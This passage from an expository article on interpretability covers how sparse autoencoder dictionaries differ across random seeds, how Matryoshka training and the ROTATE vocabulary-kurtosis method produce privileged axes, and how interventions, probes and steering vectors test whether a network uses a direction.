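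Sparsity can also select directions that aren't features. If the two features often occur together, many inputs are (1, 1), which the first dictionary rebuilds with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Adding a third direction along the diagonal reduces the penalty for these inputs to 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room, training will add this direction even though the network has only two features. A large dictionary may therefore contain an entry for "red triangle" as well as, or instead of, entries for "red" and "triangle", depending on how often they occur together in the data.

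### Do dictionaries from different seeds agree?

The data and the sparsity assumption don't fully determine the dictionary, because autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on three language models. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 directions shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. ReLU autoencoders with the L1 penalty agreed better than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

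The disagreement comes entirely from the analyst's method, since the language model and its vectors were the same in every run. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, points out that when a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, infinitely many dictionaries can satisfy the same objective equally well. In that study, directions matched across seeds had an average cosine of about 0.35.

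The features that do recur seem to be the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar one in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text. Groups of them still covered low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds, so they weren't just noise, but each run divided those subspaces differently. This resembles PCA with tied variances, where the data determine the plane but not the axes inside it.

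Changes to the training can improve the agreement. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a significant gain for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 directions on Gemma 2 2B. It measures agreement as the average cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. At that model's width of 2,304, random dictionaries would score only about 0.09, so chance matches are a minor concern.

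Earlier work had reported very stable dictionaries from archetypal autoencoders, which build their directions from mixtures of data points. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the runs being compared had started from the same dictionary, so their agreement at the end of training can't show that the method made them converge.

### Matryoshka training

An analyst who controls the training can build the choice of axes into the loss. Matryoshka training computes the loss on the first m coordinates alone, for several values of m, and sums the results. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, by Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, examines how this affects the axes when m takes every value from 1 to d.

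The clearest case is a linear autoencoder, which computes z = Bx and rebuilds x as z₁a₁ + … + z_d a_d. Its ordinary loss permits any invertible change of coordinates. The full Matryoshka loss is

Σₘ |x − (z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ)|²

The best reconstruction from m coordinates is the projection of x onto the first m principal components, and one autoencoder can achieve this for every m at once. The reconstructions from m and m − 1 coordinates then differ by zₘaₘ, so this term must be the part of x along the mth principal component. If the variances are distinct, this fixes every coordinate apart from its sign and scale. Giving the vectors aₘ length 1 also fixes the scale.

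In practice, training applies the loss only at spaced sizes, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. This separates the blocks of coordinates from each other, but each block can still rotate internally. Coordinate 17 would then belong to the block from 17 to 32 and could be any direction in that 16-dimensional space.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, Talukder and colleagues found that the full version matched the principal components almost perfectly, except among later components with nearly equal variances. The version with spaced sizes did worse. They then replaced reconstruction with a loss that rewards separating labelled classes. They tested this on synthetic data in which they had made the directions that best separated the classes perpendicular to the leading principal components, and the axes followed the class-separating directions. On the real pictures, no method aligned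 well, probably because training didn't reach the optimum.

They also trained a nonlinear classifier of handwritten digits with 16 coordinates. About three coordinates were enough for nearly full accuracy, while a rival method that penalised later coordinates more heavily needed about six. A coordinate's average size closely tracked how well it could separate the digits on its own, with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.85 for the rival method.

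These axes are privileged by design but need not be interpretable. A first coordinate that must separate ten digits as well as possible by itself will probably mix many properties of their shapes.

### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

An MLP layer already has privileged axes, its neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into simpler parts without running the model on any text. It relies on the language model's vocabulary, whose axes have a clear meaning because each one is a token.

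Let w be one of a neuron's weight vectors in the space of the residual stream. Its dot products with the output vectors of all the tokens show which tokens it points toward or away from. Rotating the stream turns w and the token vectors together, so these scores don't depend on the stream's native axes. Avrahamy and colleagues calculate the kurtosis of the scores across the vocabulary. A high value means that a few tokens have scores far from zero and the rest have scores close to it. For neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts, the median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons in Llama 2 7B, and at the 95th in OLMo 7B.

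ROTATE then looks for a vector v = Rw, where R is a reflection, that maximises

λ log(1 + K) + cos(v, w)

Here K is the kurtosis minus 3. A reflection can carry w to any other vector of the same length, so the method finds a single direction rather than a new set of perpendicular axes, despite its name. That direction lies near w and concentrates on a few tokens. To find further directions, the method hides the tokens that dominated the last one and repeats the search, 50 times for each weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

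To test a channel, they had a language model describe it, then write texts that fitted the description and others that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the first set. They tried 100 random neurons in each of four layers:

| Model and layer | ROTATE | Better of two autoencoder baselines | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
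| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

In a second test, a language model read a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel's description out of five. It succeeded 49 to 60 per cent of the time with ROTATE's descriptions and at most 49 per cent of the time with the autoencoders'. The comparison somewhat favours ROTATE, because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons.

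The search also found similar channels across four seeds, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched channels. The pull towards w makes some similarity inevitable, but different channels of the same neuron had an average absolute cosine of only about 0.2, so the pull doesn't explain most of the agreement. This consistency shows that the search is reliable given its objective. By design, the search can't find functions of a neuron that aren't directly connected with particular tokens, such as tracking position or adjusting the model's confidence.

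### Testing whether the network uses a direction

A reasonable objection to all these methods is that the axes come from the analyst's assumptions and the data, and may have nothing to do with how the network computes. Varimax found clean axes in a table of newspaper words without any network. An embedding of the same articles might well have similar axes because it preserves the structure of the text. An identifiability theorem doesn't remove the objection, since it shows only that the axes are unique if the analyst's assumptions hold.

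The way to find out is to intervene. Let u be the direction, with length 1, and x the network's vector for some input. Replacing x by

x + (c − x · u)u

sets the value along u to c and leaves everything perpendicular to u alone. The rest of the network then runs as usual. If u encodes whether the subject is plural, changing its value should switch the verb from "is" to "are" and do little else. The later layers' response doesn't depend on how the analyst found u. A fair test also makes changes of the same size along random directions, and along other directions with similar variance, because a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output.

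The choice of c matters too. Suppose the next layer adds coordinates 1 and 2, but coordinate 2 is zero for every real input. Setting coordinate 2 to 5 changes the output, even though the network never uses that coordinate to represent anything. Taking c from another real input avoids this mistake, because c is then zero and the output stays the same.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested their channels by removing them from the weights. When they removed a channel from a neuron's input weights, the neuron's response fell towards zero on the texts they had assigned to that channel and barely changed on others. This result follows partly from the method, because removing v from w lowers w · x by (w · v)(v · x), and they had assigned each text to the channel with the largest v · x. The test on output weights is more convincing. They had the model put a neuron's output vector into words, and removing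 a channel made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 per cent rarer. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made them slightly more common.

The results of interventions can also be more stable than the directions themselves. *PhysSAE* found that causal effects were localised to a similar degree across separately trained physics networks, even though the dictionary directions varied between autoencoder seeds.

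The intervention can be part of the search. Distributed alignment search, which Avrahamy and colleagues cite as related to their method, uses gradient descent to learn an orthogonal matrix. The matrix is trained so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The swap depends only on the subspace those coordinates span, so the method can identify a subspace but not individual axes within it. The swap must also work on new inputs, because the search has already used the outputs to choose the directions.

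Probes and steering vectors avoid the problem of choosing axes altogether. In a rotated copy of a model, a probe can turn with the points, and so can a steering vector. If adding αu to x has some effect in the original, adding αQu in the copy has the same effect, because

Qx + αQu = Q(x + αu)

Both methods assume only that some direction can capture the property. A probe can succeed on a property that the network encodes but never uses, so the probe's direction must be tested with the same interventions as any other direction.

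People sometimes use a probe's weights as a steering vector, but this shortcut depends on the coordinates. It is safe if the coordinates are arbitrary only up to a rotation, but not if they are arbitrary up to any invertible matrix, as they are for the value vectors in an attention head. Suppose the probe and the steering vector are both (1, 1). If we multiply the second coordinate of every vector by five, the steering vector must become (1, 5) to have the same effect, while the probe must become (1, 0.2) to make the same predictions. The two directions are then 67 degrees apart.
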